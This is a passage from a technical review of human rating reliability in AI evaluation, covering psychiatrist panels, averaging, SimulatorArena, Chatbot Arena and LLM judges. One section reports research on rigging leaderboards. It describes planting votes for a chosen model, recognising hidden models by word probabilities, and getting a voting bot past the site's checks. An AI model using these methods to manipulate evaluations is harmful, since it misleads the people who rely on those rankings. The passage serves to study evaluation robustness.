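Jafari and colleagues are inconsistent about which end of their two harm scales is better. In their methods section and rubric, 5 is the best score and means no foreseeable harm. In their results, they say that higher scores indicate more potential harm. They therefore interpret C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 as a sign that C found the responses more dangerous than the other raters did, and they attribute both C's high harm scores and C's low quality scores to the same strictness.

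The rubric's version is almost certainly right. The psychiatrists saw its full descriptions on screen as they scored. If the other version were right, all three psychiatrists, including A, whose other scores were the most generous, would have judged the average response to be close to causing death or irreversible harm.

C therefore found the responses almost harmless but poor in empathy and boundaries. B was the strictest about harm, although C had appeared to be the severest judge throughout, so a single number can't describe each psychiatrist's severity. Any correction would have to treat each factor separately, because raising all of C's scores to match A's overall average would push C's harm scores, already the highest of the three psychiatrists', past the top of the scale.

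### Suicide and ADHD

Raters disagreed more on responses about suicidal thoughts, where the average deviation was 0.598, than on those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where it was 0.461. Jafari says in Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* that the problem is worst when users are suicidal or in danger of self-harm.

The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The gap is 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and each category has 36 responses to only nine messages. Jafari and colleagues report a p-value of 0.022, but ten categories make 45 pairs, and this pair contrasts the second-largest disagreement with the smallest. Raters disagreed slightly more about responses on hallucinations (0.602) than about those on suicide.

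The responses to suicidal users may have differed more in quality, so a larger deviation does not necessarily mean a less reliable score. Checking this would require a separate ICC for each category, which the paper doesn't give.

### Three clinical outlooks

After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. A put safety first and asked whether a response could hurt someone. B cared most about whether a response would lead the person to seek help, since someone who gets a cold but safe answer may close the chat and not try again. C stressed culture and developmental stage, because a response that suits one community may be wrong for another.

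Jafari and colleagues attribute the largest gaps in the scores to these outlooks. This explanation fits A reasonably well, since someone who mainly looks for danger will find little to mark down in mostly harmless answers. It fits B and C less well. B named empathy as one of the two most important qualities, but B's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated at 0.90, which looks more like one overall impression than special attention to empathy. C's most extreme scores were for whether the assistant disclosed that it was an AI, which has little to do with culture.

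The researchers also held the interviews after seeing where the raters disagreed, in order to explain those patterns. Professionals can usually give good reasons for a score, even one they might not give again. No psychiatrist scored a response twice, so nobody knows how much of the remaining disagreement came from individual psychiatrists being inconsistent. It could be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite research in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies in a difficult borderline category and repeated their own diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

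### Can the disagreement be averaged away?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that averaging scores or adding raters cannot resolve it. They doubt that longer training would help, because experts who talk for long enough may conform to the group. They also argue that there is no correct answer for discussion to uncover.

Averaging cannot settle a dispute about standards. If half of all psychiatrists insist on disclosure and half don't, a larger panel will only measure the midpoint more precisely. A company deciding whether a response is good enough to release still has to choose a standard.

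The problem is smaller when comparing models, because all three psychiatrists scored every response, so consistent differences in how high they score cancel out. On boundaries, C gave nearly every response the same score, so the comparison rested mostly on A and B. A ranking would be less reliable if the psychiatrists disagreed about which model is better, but the published figures give little evidence of whether they did. The psychiatrists' boundary scores differed by an average of 0.921 points for GPT-5 and 0.758 for Grok-4. Since C's scores hardly varied, the most likely reason for the larger gap on GPT-5 is that A or B scored it higher than Grok-4.

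The study is good evidence that 90 minutes of training did not give these three people a common standard. It is unknown whether a second session, held after a first batch of real scores, would have done so. A and C could have found out within minutes that they were reading the boundaries factor differently. With only three raters, one unusual reading also strongly affects every coefficient. Jafari and colleagues fairly describe their result as an existence proof that other panels should replicate.

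### Six clinicians with a checklist

Raters agreed much more on a closely related task in a study with a more detailed rubric. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested a rubric called VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, most of whom showed some risk of suicide. Three of six clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety. Their alpha was 0.77, compared with a pooled alpha of 0.147 for the psychiatrists.

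The clinicians completed a 30-item form with a written criterion for each item, whereas the psychiatrists rated each response on eight general scales. The items covered specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. The rubric also resolves the question that divided A and C, because it classifies a chatbot's failure to disclose its AI status as "suboptimal" with low potential for harm.

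Other differences also favoured agreement. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which had also developed the rubric, and they may have shared its habits and policies. After each set of 30 conversations, the researchers checked agreement and gave the clinicians general feedback. The conversations also varied widely, with 31 per cent of ratings in the best category and 24 per cent in the most harmful one, so the clinicians had larger differences to agree on. The study can't show which of these mattered most.

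Even with the checklist, the clinicians sometimes disagreed seriously. At least one of the three dissented on 25 per cent of ratings, which Bentley and colleagues report as the rate of disagreement. Any two of them disagreed 17 per cent of the time. In more than a quarter of those disagreements, one clinician chose the best category and the other the most harmful. The rubric bases the rating on the worst behaviour found, so a different answer to one item can move a chatbot from the best category to the most harmful.

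Agreement can vary almost as much within one study, where the raters and texts stay the same. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored models' replies to a user whose delusions grew over time. The single-rater ICC was 0.82 for how far the model had recognised the problem, but 0.28 for psychoeducation (explaining mental illness to the user). The second ICC may be lower simply because psychoeducation varied less between replies.

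Researchers sometimes leave out the qualities that are harder to rate. *TherapyGym* (2026), a test of therapy chatbots, dropped two parts of an established therapy rating scale because agreement was 0.35 or lower. One was the use of techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy. This makes the remaining scores more reliable, but the overall score no longer covers something a therapist would consider central.

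Another way to measure how far experts share a standard is to compare rubrics they write themselves. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers used rubrics from different clinicians to rank the same ten outputs of a clinical AI system. The median rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between clinicians was 0.47 to 0.57 in the first four experiments and 0.38 to 0.43 in the later ones. A tau of 0.5 means that two rankings put 75 per cent of pairs in the same order, compared with an average of 50 per cent for random rankings.

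A high coefficient can also come from the choice of measure. *DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports "substantial" agreement among four physicians who judged 100 simulated emergency calls, with a Gwet's AC1 above 0.70. AC1 corrects for chance differently from kappa and stays high when nearly every case passes. On one question, the system passed in 94 per cent of cases. Two raters who each passed cases at random at that rate would have an AC1 of about 0.87 and a kappa of zero. An AC1 above 0.70 therefore doesn't establish that the physicians agreed very well, though they may have.

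### Physicians and missing information

Borgohain and Mariathas studied expert disagreement on a much larger scale, using 60,896 judgements from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations for testing language models. The 186 physicians decided whether a response met a criterion, such as asking for information it needed. Two physicians judged most cases, and physicians disagreed on 22.5 per cent of all cases.

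Because 77 per cent of the judgements were passes, two physicians assigning passes at random at that rate would disagree about 35 per cent of the time. The observed disagreement rate therefore corresponds to a kappa a little under 0.4, which is far from strong agreement for physicians answering a yes-or-no question.

Differences in severity, or how readily physicians passed responses, made up only 2.4 per cent of the variance, while the criterion accounted for 15.8 per cent. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the other 81.8 per cent as disagreement or inconsistency about individual cases. This figure is too high because their statistical model has no term for the case itself, so it includes differences in answer quality on which physicians agreed. The rate of split verdicts suggests that about 60 per cent of the variance is disagreement of some kind.

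Some physicians did apply particular criteria more strictly than their colleagues, as C did with boundaries. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for this, it accounted for about half of the 15.8 per cent. Most of the disagreement was still about individual cases, so subtracting each physician's average would not remove it.

Missing information was one identifiable cause. A separate group of physicians had labelled many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

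| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians apparently agreed about how an assistant should handle an open medical question, but disagreed when they had to guess the patient's situation. The psychiatrists described the same difficulty. B said that to rate a response, a rater had to imagine who would receive it, and another rater might imagine someone else. Giving raters a short description of the user might reduce disagreement without changing anyone's principles.

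Supplying the missing context would not remove most of the disagreement, since the labels explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. The link between missing context and disagreement may also come partly from the criteria. Physicians disagreed most over criteria about seeking context, on 30 per cent of cases, and those criteria probably applied mainly to conversations with missing context.

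### Moderate agreement and a unanimous winner

Experts who agree only moderately on scores can still agree almost completely about which of two systems is better. Li, Mo and colleagues compared an AI system with 17 practising audiologists on 58 simulated patients with hearing problems (*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, 2026). Four audiologists scored the written consultations without knowing which came from the AI. Some of the four were also among the 17, but none scored their own consultations. The raters had an hour's training with three practice cases, and two of them scored each consultation on 21 items.

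The one-rater ICC for the overall score was 0.57, but all four raters scored the AI higher on average. In the 115 cases where one rater scored both consultations for the same patient, the AI scored higher in 107, lower in five and the same in three.

The raters differed mainly in how much better they thought the AI was. On a five-point scale, its average lead was 0.64 points for one rater and 2.34 for another. The overall lead of 1.35 points was large enough that these differences did not change the winner. Leaving out any one rater still gave a lead between 1.10 and 1.60.

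The large lead also helps explain why the audiologists' ICC was twice the psychiatrists' pooled figure. About 60 per cent of the variance in the consultations' average scores came from the gap between the AI and the humans. By a rough calculation, one-rater reliability within each group was about 0.2. The audiologists may therefore have been no more consistent than the psychiatrists and had an easier distinction to make. They could identify the better group, but one rater's score would be a poor guide to which of two AI consultations was better.

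The size of the AI's lead is less certain than its direction. The rater who gave the AI a lead of 2.34 points scored only Chinese consultations, and without that rater the lead in Chinese fell from 1.75 points to about 1.3. Li and colleagues could not tell whether this rater was unusually harsh on the human audiologists or, as a native speaker, noticed more.

They also acknowledge that they used the same 21-item rubric to develop the AI's instructions, while the human audiologists never saw it. All four raters could therefore agree that the AI was better partly because its instructions reflected the scoring criteria, and no agreement figure can detect this.

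## What averaging over more raters can and cannot fix

Developers usually handle disagreement between raters by averaging their scores. This quickly reduces some errors but has no effect on others, however many raters take part.

### How reliability grows with the number of raters

A rater's score for an answer depends partly on how good the answer is and partly on things peculiar to that rater or that moment. Call the variances of these two parts $\sigma^2_q$ and $\sigma^2_e$. The reliability of one rater is then $r = \sigma^2_q/(\sigma^2_q + \sigma^2_e)$. If *k* raters score the same answers and deviate independently of one another, averaging leaves $\sigma^2_q$ as it is and divides $\sigma^2_e$ by *k*. This gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the average:

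$$r_k = \frac{\sigma^2_q}{\sigma^2_q + \sigma^2_e/k} = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

The three psychiatrists who scored mental health advice had a single-rater reliability of 0.269 overall and 0.087 for boundaries, the least reliable factor. Averaging their scores raises the overall reliability to 0.525 (0.807/1.538).

| Number of raters | Starting from 0.269 | Starting from 0.087 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
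| 3 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 42 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Reaching 0.8 therefore takes 11 psychiatrists for the pooled scores and 42 for boundaries. Reaching 0.9 would take 25 and 95.

These numbers assume that the additional raters would resemble the three in the study. They are also sensitive to the single-rater reliability of 0.269, which is a rough estimate because it comes from only three people. If the true value were 0.20, the panel would need 16 raters to reach 0.8, and if it were 0.35, it would need eight.

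The figure of 42 also counts differences in the psychiatrists' severity as error. If the same psychiatrists score every response and only the ranking matters, single-rater reliability for boundaries is around 0.3, and ten psychiatrists would be enough.

### Whose standard the average measures

A larger panel gives a more precise estimate of the average rating in the pool it was drawn from. Suppose that 70 per cent of psychiatrists in one country give a response a 2 because it doesn't disclose that it comes from an AI, and the other 30 per cent give it a 4. A large panel there will average about 2.6, while one in a country with the opposite proportions will average about 3.4. With 1,000 raters each, both averages would be accurate to within about 0.06 points, but the 0.8-point gap between them would remain, and neither panel's own reliability figure would reveal it.

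Averaging also preserves any bias that the raters share. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a judge who favours whichever answer appears first. Showing each pair in both orders reveals this bias, because the judge's verdict changes with the order, but it can't reveal a shared preference for long answers.

### Averages in SimulatorArena

In *SimulatorArena*, where people and simulated users scored the same nine assistants, the effect of averaging differs sharply between the two tasks. These are the average scores that people gave their conversations, out of 10:

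| Assistant | Mathematics tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.41 | 8.45 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.20 | 8.47 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.18 | 8.82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.98 | 8.53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 | 8.63 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.20 | 8.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.70 | 8.67 |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.67 | 5.92 |
| Phi-3 small | 5.61 | 7.45 |

Dou and colleagues compared human and simulated scores for single conversations, 27 groups of conversations, and the nine assistants. The table below gives the results for the simulated user that copied people's interaction style. Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, while Pearson correlation also accounts for the distances between them.

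| What the scores describe | Tutoring: rank | Tutoring: Pearson | Writing: rank | Writing: Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| One group | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| One assistant | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.91 |

In tutoring, agreement rises at each step because averaging reduces noise, even though the simulator scores individual conversations no better. If scores from users of the same assistant have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, as the matched pairs suggested, differences between assistants make up only a quarter of the variance in single human scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, reliability rises from 0.25 for a single score to 0.94 for an average of 47 conversations, roughly the number per assistant. Averaging the simulator's scores reduces their noise too.

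With only nine assistants, though, a rank correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The plain simulator, which was given only the task, did worse than the interaction-style one on single conversations and groups but better on whole assistants, where its correlation was 0.97. Two swaps between neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking would produce that correlation, so this reversal depends on a few close rankings.

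In document writing, all 11 versions of the simulator had a rank correlation between 0.17 and 0.47 for whole assistants, but a Pearson correlation between 0.86 and 0.96. The two measures differ because of the two Phi-3 models. The other seven assistants are within 0.37 points of one another, while Phi-3 small is a point behind them and Phi-3 medium is two and a half points behind. A simulator that gave Phi-3 medium a low score and every other assistant the same higher score would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.91 with the human averages. If it ranked Phi-3 medium last and the other eight in random order, its rank correlation would average 0.30. A simulator could therefore roughly match the published figures just by giving a low score to one very weak assistant.

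### How much 51 ratings can tell

Each assistant in document writing received 51 ratings. Dou and colleagues don't publish the spread of scores around each average, so calculating a margin of error requires assuming one. The disagreements between matched pairs suggest a standard deviation of about 1.3. With that value, the standard error of an average is $1.3/\sqrt{51}$, or 0.18 points, and the 95 per cent margin of error for the gap between two assistants' averages is about half a point either way.

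The largest gap among the seven close assistants is 0.37 points, between Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. If all seven were equally good, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.49 points between the highest and lowest averages, so the scores give no grounds for ranking them. Both Phi-3 models are clearly worse than the rest. In tutoring, where a similar calculation gives a margin of about 0.7 points, GPT-4o is clearly ahead of Llama 3.1 8B but not of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

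The true margins may be wider. The 1.3 figure comes from users who shared a task, while these averages mix many tasks. The ratings are also not independent, since 75 workers supplied all 459 of them. Dou and colleagues say the data are for testing simulators, not for ranking assistants, because users chose their own tasks.

More ratings would narrow the margins of error but make a study more expensive. A study would need about 194 ratings per assistant to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.37 points, and about 2,650 to have the same chance of detecting a gap of 0.1 points. Each document conversation cost $6.50, so comparing two assistants would cost about $2,500 for the larger gap and $34,000 for the smaller.

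### Removing severity from the scores

Researchers can try to remove differences in severity, rather than average them out, by subtracting each rater's average score from that rater's scores. That average also reflects which assistants the rater happened to try, so whether the correction helps depends on how many ratings each person gave.

Suppose the variance between users of the same assistant, about 1.7, consists of 0.3 from severity and 1.4 from everything else, and that assistants differ with a variance of 0.8. For a rater who scored six conversations, the baseline for each score is the mean of the other five. Subtracting that baseline removes the severity variance of 0.3 but adds a variance of (1.4 + 0.8)/5, or 0.44, which makes the comparison slightly worse. With 20 ratings per rater, the added variance falls to about 0.12 and the correction is worthwhile. The adjusted scores also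 show only whether an assistant is better than the others the rater saw, not whether it is good.

Having every rater score every assistant avoids the problem, and is easy when raters read short transcripts. In *SimulatorArena*, though, each worker would have needed more than three hours to hold nine conversations of over 20 minutes each. Repeating the same task would also change the conversations, since the worker would learn from earlier attempts what to ask for. The gain is modest if raters differ little in severity. With the invented variances above, the standard error of the difference between two assistants would fall only from 0.26 to 0.23.

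Having raters choose between two answers removes differences in their severity without any calculation, but each choice provides little information when the assistants are close. If one assistant would win 55 per cent of comparisons, a study needs about 780 votes for an 80 per cent chance of detecting its lead. If it would win 52 per cent, the study needs about 4,900. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students were no more reliable when choosing than when scoring, so greater reliability doesn't obviously make up for the detail lost by choosing.

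Statistical models make better use of incomplete data. A mixed-effects model assumes that raters' severities follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. It then corrects only partly for the apparent severity of raters with few ratings. In the example above, it would remove about 56 per cent of the apparent severity of a worker with six ratings, whereas subtracting the worker's average removes all of it, including the part that is noise.

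The many-facet Rasch model, described earlier for ordered scores, can also correct yes-or-no judgements for differences in rater severity. Shin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*, applied it to 249 exchanges between students on a C++ course and a tutoring chatbot. Two experts judged whether each reply met five criteria, such as finding the student's mistake. The experts barely differed in severity, so the correction can't have changed much. The model was more useful for comparing the criteria. The chatbot had the most trouble identifying and locating mistakes, but its advice was usually accurate.

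Such a model would need more terms, and more data to estimate them, for raters like the three psychiatrists, whose severity differed from factor to factor. Shin and colleagues also fix the average severity of their experts at zero. If both experts were unusually strict, the criteria would appear more difficult in the model's estimates than they are. Plain averages have the same limit, since no correction within a panel can show how the panel compares with people outside it.

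These models also need raters whose work overlaps. If one group scores only assistant A and another scores only assistant B, no model can separate the quality of the assistants from the strictness of the groups. Having a few raters score both assistants, or having both groups score a few of the same transcripts, makes that separation possible.

### More raters or more items

With money for a fixed number of ratings, researchers have to choose between more raters per item and more items. When every rater scores every assistant on every task, the chapter by Stanford AIMS Lab gives the variance of the error in comparing assistants, here in the terms of the score model:

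$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{\sigma^2_{AT}}{n_T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{AR}}{n_R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{n_T\,n_R}$$

Adding tasks ($n_T$) reduces the error from assistants' strengths and weaknesses on particular tasks, while adding raters ($n_R$) reduces the error from individual taste in assistants. Adding either also reduces the remaining noise. The following example uses invented variances of 0.2, 0.1 and 1.2, with 600 ratings per assistant.

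| Design | Standard error of an assistant's average |
|---|---|
| 600 tasks, 1 rater | 0.32 |
| 120 tasks, 5 raters | 0.15 |
| 30 tasks, 20 raters | 0.12 |
| 5 tasks, 120 raters | 0.21 |

The first design is the worst because the only rater's taste affects all 600 scores, so it doesn't average out. If 600 different people each rate one task, their tastes do average out, and the standard error falls to about 0.05 even with a severity variance of 0.3 added. It is therefore better to spread the ratings over many people than to have a few people do most of them. However, this requires recruiting 600 people, which is rarely possible with psychiatrists, and it leaves no second rating of any conversation from which to measure reliability.

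*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) uses real ratings to compare studies that collect the same total number of ratings, either one for each of *n* documents or two for each of half as many. Collecting one rating per document consistently gave a more stable ranking of systems.

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, say the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and reliable results often need more than ten. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that, for the same total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item can be better than collecting fewer.

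The two sides are answering different questions. Korn and Welty's advice comes from simulations in Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), *Forest vs Tree*, where the models being compared do the same job as the raters, such as labelling comments as toxic or harmless. The simulation draws model A's labels from the same distribution as the human labels, corrupts some of model B's, and tests how many items and raters it takes to show that A matches people better. Many of the measures test whether a model reproduces the split in human opinion on each item. These need many raters per item, because three are too few to tell whether a comment divides the public 60 to 40 or 90 to 10. Estimating a chat assistant's average score doesn't require that many.

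Korn and Welty add that more items help most when the measure is agreement with the majority label. Later results from the same group suggest this depends on the data. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for chatbot conversations labelled for safety, a test needed 5,000 ratings to detect a difference in majority-label accuracy and worked best with 40 raters per conversation. For social media comments labelled for toxicity, one rater per comment worked best.

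The 2026 study also measures how many more ratings are needed when the same people rate repeatedly. The toxicity comments came in batches of 20, and the same workers labelled every comment in a batch. In the simulation, 500 ratings were enough to detect the difference in accuracy when every rating was treated as independent, but 2,500 were needed when the batches were kept together. An unusually strict worker shifts the ratings of all 20 comments in a batch, so those ratings aren't 20 separate opinions. If severity makes up 18 per cent of the variance, as in the invented example above, 20 ratings from one person estimate an average score about as precisely as one rating from each of five people.

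A study that doesn't account for which rater gave each rating will report margins of error that are too narrow. In a simulation on the chatbot conversations with 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 without accounting for the rater and 0.045 with it. Many published datasets don't record which rater gave which score, so this correction is impossible for them.

### How few votes can move a leaderboard

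Public leaderboards have far more ratings than any of these studies, but their rankings can still depend on a few votes. Chatbot Arena turns votes between pairs of answers into scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

The scores $\theta$ are the ones that best fit all the votes, with a tie counted as half a win and half a loss. A vote pulls harder on a model's score when its result is more surprising. If a model is expected to beat some opponent 90 per cent of the time, a loss pulls its score down nine times as hard as a win pushes it up.

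Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how careless voters would affect this ranking. They took about 55,000 real votes on 64 models, replaced a share of the votes with random ones, and followed three models.

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
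| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

Two of the three models moved five places when a tenth of the votes were random. But Llama-2-13b-chat first fell two places and then rose above its original rank, which looks more like chance than a steady effect of the random votes. With about 1,700 votes per model on average, the win rates already had a standard error of over one percentage point. Models in the middle of the table could well have changed places in a new sample, even if every vote had been careful.

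More votes can make up for random voting. If a tenth of votes are coin tosses, a model that would otherwise win 60 per cent of the time wins 59 per cent. It is still ahead, and about 23 per cent more votes restore the lost precision. Hostile votes all push the result in the same direction, so collecting more votes doesn't reduce the error if the hostile share stays the same. When Zhao and colleagues had 10 per cent of votes go to a chosen model regardless of the answers, Llama-2-7b-chat rose from 21st to 17th and Mistral's model from 36th to 29th.

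Hiding the models' names offers limited protection against planted votes, since developers can recognise their own model's answers by checking how probable each word is under that model. Zhao and colleagues recognised 91 to 100 per cent of their three target models' answers this way, and wrongly attributed 10 to 13 per cent of other models' answers to them. In October 2024 they also got a voting program past the site's bot checks, casting only ties to avoid distorting the results. Min and colleagues later found that a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million could significantly change the top ranks, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025).

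Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of genuine votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the score gap between two models, drops the most influential votes and recalculates the scores.

| Ranking | Who judged | Votes or games removed to change the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 |
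| Webdev Arena (web design) | People | 18 of 10,501 |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 |
| NBA basketball | Nobody: game results | 17 of 109,892 |

In the two decisive Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without those votes, it overtook another version of GPT-4 for first place. Removing two votes at random would almost never have this effect, so the result is weak evidence of how often rankings change by accident. It does show that the top two were practically tied, and a leaderboard could have listed them as joint first without losing meaningful information. However, Huang and colleagues found that even in rankings built from confidence intervals, removing a small set of votes could leave no sole leader.

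They suggest that MT-Bench's ranking is more robust than Chatbot Arena's because MT-Bench used expert annotators and carefully designed questions. The experts are unlikely to be the main reason, since the ranking is also fairly robust when a language model does the judging. GPT-4's large lead over the other five models in MT-Bench probably matters more. The basketball result supports this, because a ranking that involved no human judgement was almost as fragile as Chatbot Arena's.

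Filtering out bad votes is difficult because they resemble honest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed computer science undergraduates to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system, with clear guidelines and unlimited time. Their agreement, measured with a multi-rater version of kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across the qualities they judged and the pairs of models they compared. A filter for people who often disagree with others would have removed some of these students. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing each user's overall ranking of the models with everyone else's, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. This method works only for users who vote often enough to have a ranking, and it could exclude a careful voter with unusual taste.

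## Human ratings as the standard for automatic judges and simulated users

Rating every new version of an assistant by hand is slow and expensive, so developers also use language models to score its answers or to play its users. They decide whether to trust these substitutes by comparing the substitutes' scores with human scores. But human scores vary so much that even a perfect substitute would often seem wrong.

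### How noisy ratings limit a judge's correlation

Suppose an LLM judge gives every response exactly the average score that a very large panel of raters would give it. A developer who has only one person's score for each response will still see a correlation well below 1, because that person's scores contain noise. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of this effect in 1904:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_{\text{judge}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{human}}}$$

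Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation that would remain without noise in either set of scores. The formula assumes that the judge's noise is unrelated to the rater's. The three psychiatrists who scored mental health advice had a single-rater reliability of 0.27, so even a perfect, noise-free judge could reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.27}$, or about 0.52, with one rater's scores. Averaging several raters' scores raises this limit.

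| Human ratings | Ceiling with one rater | Ceiling with the panel's average |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists, boundaries | 0.29 | 0.47 (three raters) |
| Psychiatrists, all factors | 0.52 | 0.72 (three raters) |
| Readers of film dialogues, satisfaction | 0.55 | 0.83 (about five raters) |
| Audiologists, overall score | 0.75 | 0.85 (two raters) |

A correlation of 0.45 with single ratings would therefore be close to the limit for the psychiatrists but well short of it for the audiologists.

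These ceilings count severity as noise. If one psychiatrist scored every response, severity wouldn't affect the correlation, and the ceiling for boundaries would be about 0.55 instead of 0.29.

Developers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by its ceiling. For a judge that correlates at 0.40 with single psychiatrists' scores, the estimate is 0.77. But with only three raters, the psychiatrists' reliability could plausibly be 0.20, which would raise the estimate to 0.89, or 0.35, which would lower it to 0.68.

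The highest correlation that automatic judges or simulated users could reach with participants' ratings is unknown, because each conversation has only one user. In *SimulatorArena*, the simulated users' scores for single tutoring conversations correlated with the real users' scores at about 0.4, which could be mediocre or close to the maximum. Outside readers can't settle this, since they may not know what the user wanted. Asking users to rescore their own conversations some weeks later would give a rough estimate of the noise in their ratings.

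### Judges that disagree with themselves

The judge's own reliability also matters. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models as judges on 761 comparisons from MT-Bench, three times each with the same prompt. Krippendorff's alpha between a model's own runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3 per cent of cases. If alpha is treated as a reliability, a judge as consistent as Qwen 3 could correlate at most about 0.39 with single psychiatrists' scores. Newer models may be more consistent.

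Turning off the randomness in a judge model's output makes the model perfectly consistent, but not more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier tested this on a separate task, spotting summaries that contradicted the original article.

| Judge | Average single run | Randomness off | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

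An automatic judge with randomness turned off repeats its mistakes. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning it off also hurts accuracy, but the losses are no larger than the usual variation between runs. The gains from a majority vote are clearer.

### When a judge matches the average better than a person does

An automatic judge can match a panel's average better than an individual rater can, because the individual's scores are noisy. Suppose three psychiatrists average their scores and a fourth scores the same responses. With a single-rater reliability of 0.27, the fourth psychiatrist's scores would correlate with the average at about 0.38. A judge without noise would exceed that correlation if its true correlation with psychiatrists' opinion were above 0.52.

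A correlation of 0.52 is a low threshold because it accounts for only 27 per cent of the variance. If single raters had a reliability of 0.8, the judge would need a true correlation of 0.89 to outperform one of them. A judge can therefore outperform individual people most easily on tasks where people agree least.

Nor does matching the average make the judge right, because a judge that shares the panel's biases will match it more closely.

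The comparison is also unfair if the average includes the person's own scores. A psychiatrist's scores would correlate at 0.72 with the average of a panel of three that included them, but at only 0.38 with the average of a panel of three others.

In *Rating Roulette*, people matched the majority human vote on MT-Bench 82.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71.9 per cent for Qwen 3 and 67.1 per cent for GPT-4. The human figure may be inflated by counting each person's own vote towards the majority. In the original MT-Bench study, two people agreed on 63 per cent of comparisons when ties counted as a verdict. At that rate, if every split between two voters is settled in favour of one of them, the average voter matches the "majority" 81.5 per cent of the time. The gap is much smaller when measured by alpha, which compares raters directly: 0.48 between people, 0.43 between people and Qwen 3,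 and 0.40 between people and GPT-4.

### Clear and disputed items

If noise in the human ratings explains a judge's apparent errors, the judge should do better on items where people agree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested this with UPHELD, a dataset built mainly on conversations written by professional scriptwriters. Language models wrote alternatives to the next line of each conversation. Five annotators compared each alternative with the writer's line for content and style, and said whether it was a reasonable reply. The dataset has labels for 30,715 of these alternatives.

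The annotators' average kappa was 0.33, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. The table below shows how often an LLM judge gave the annotators' most common score. The second column apparently shows the average share of annotators who gave that score.

| Agreement among annotators | Annotators who gave the winning score | Judge using a 1–5 scale | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
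| Two of five | 47% | 34% | 76% |
| Three or four of five | 69% | 38% | 80% |
| All five | 100% | 63% | 93% |

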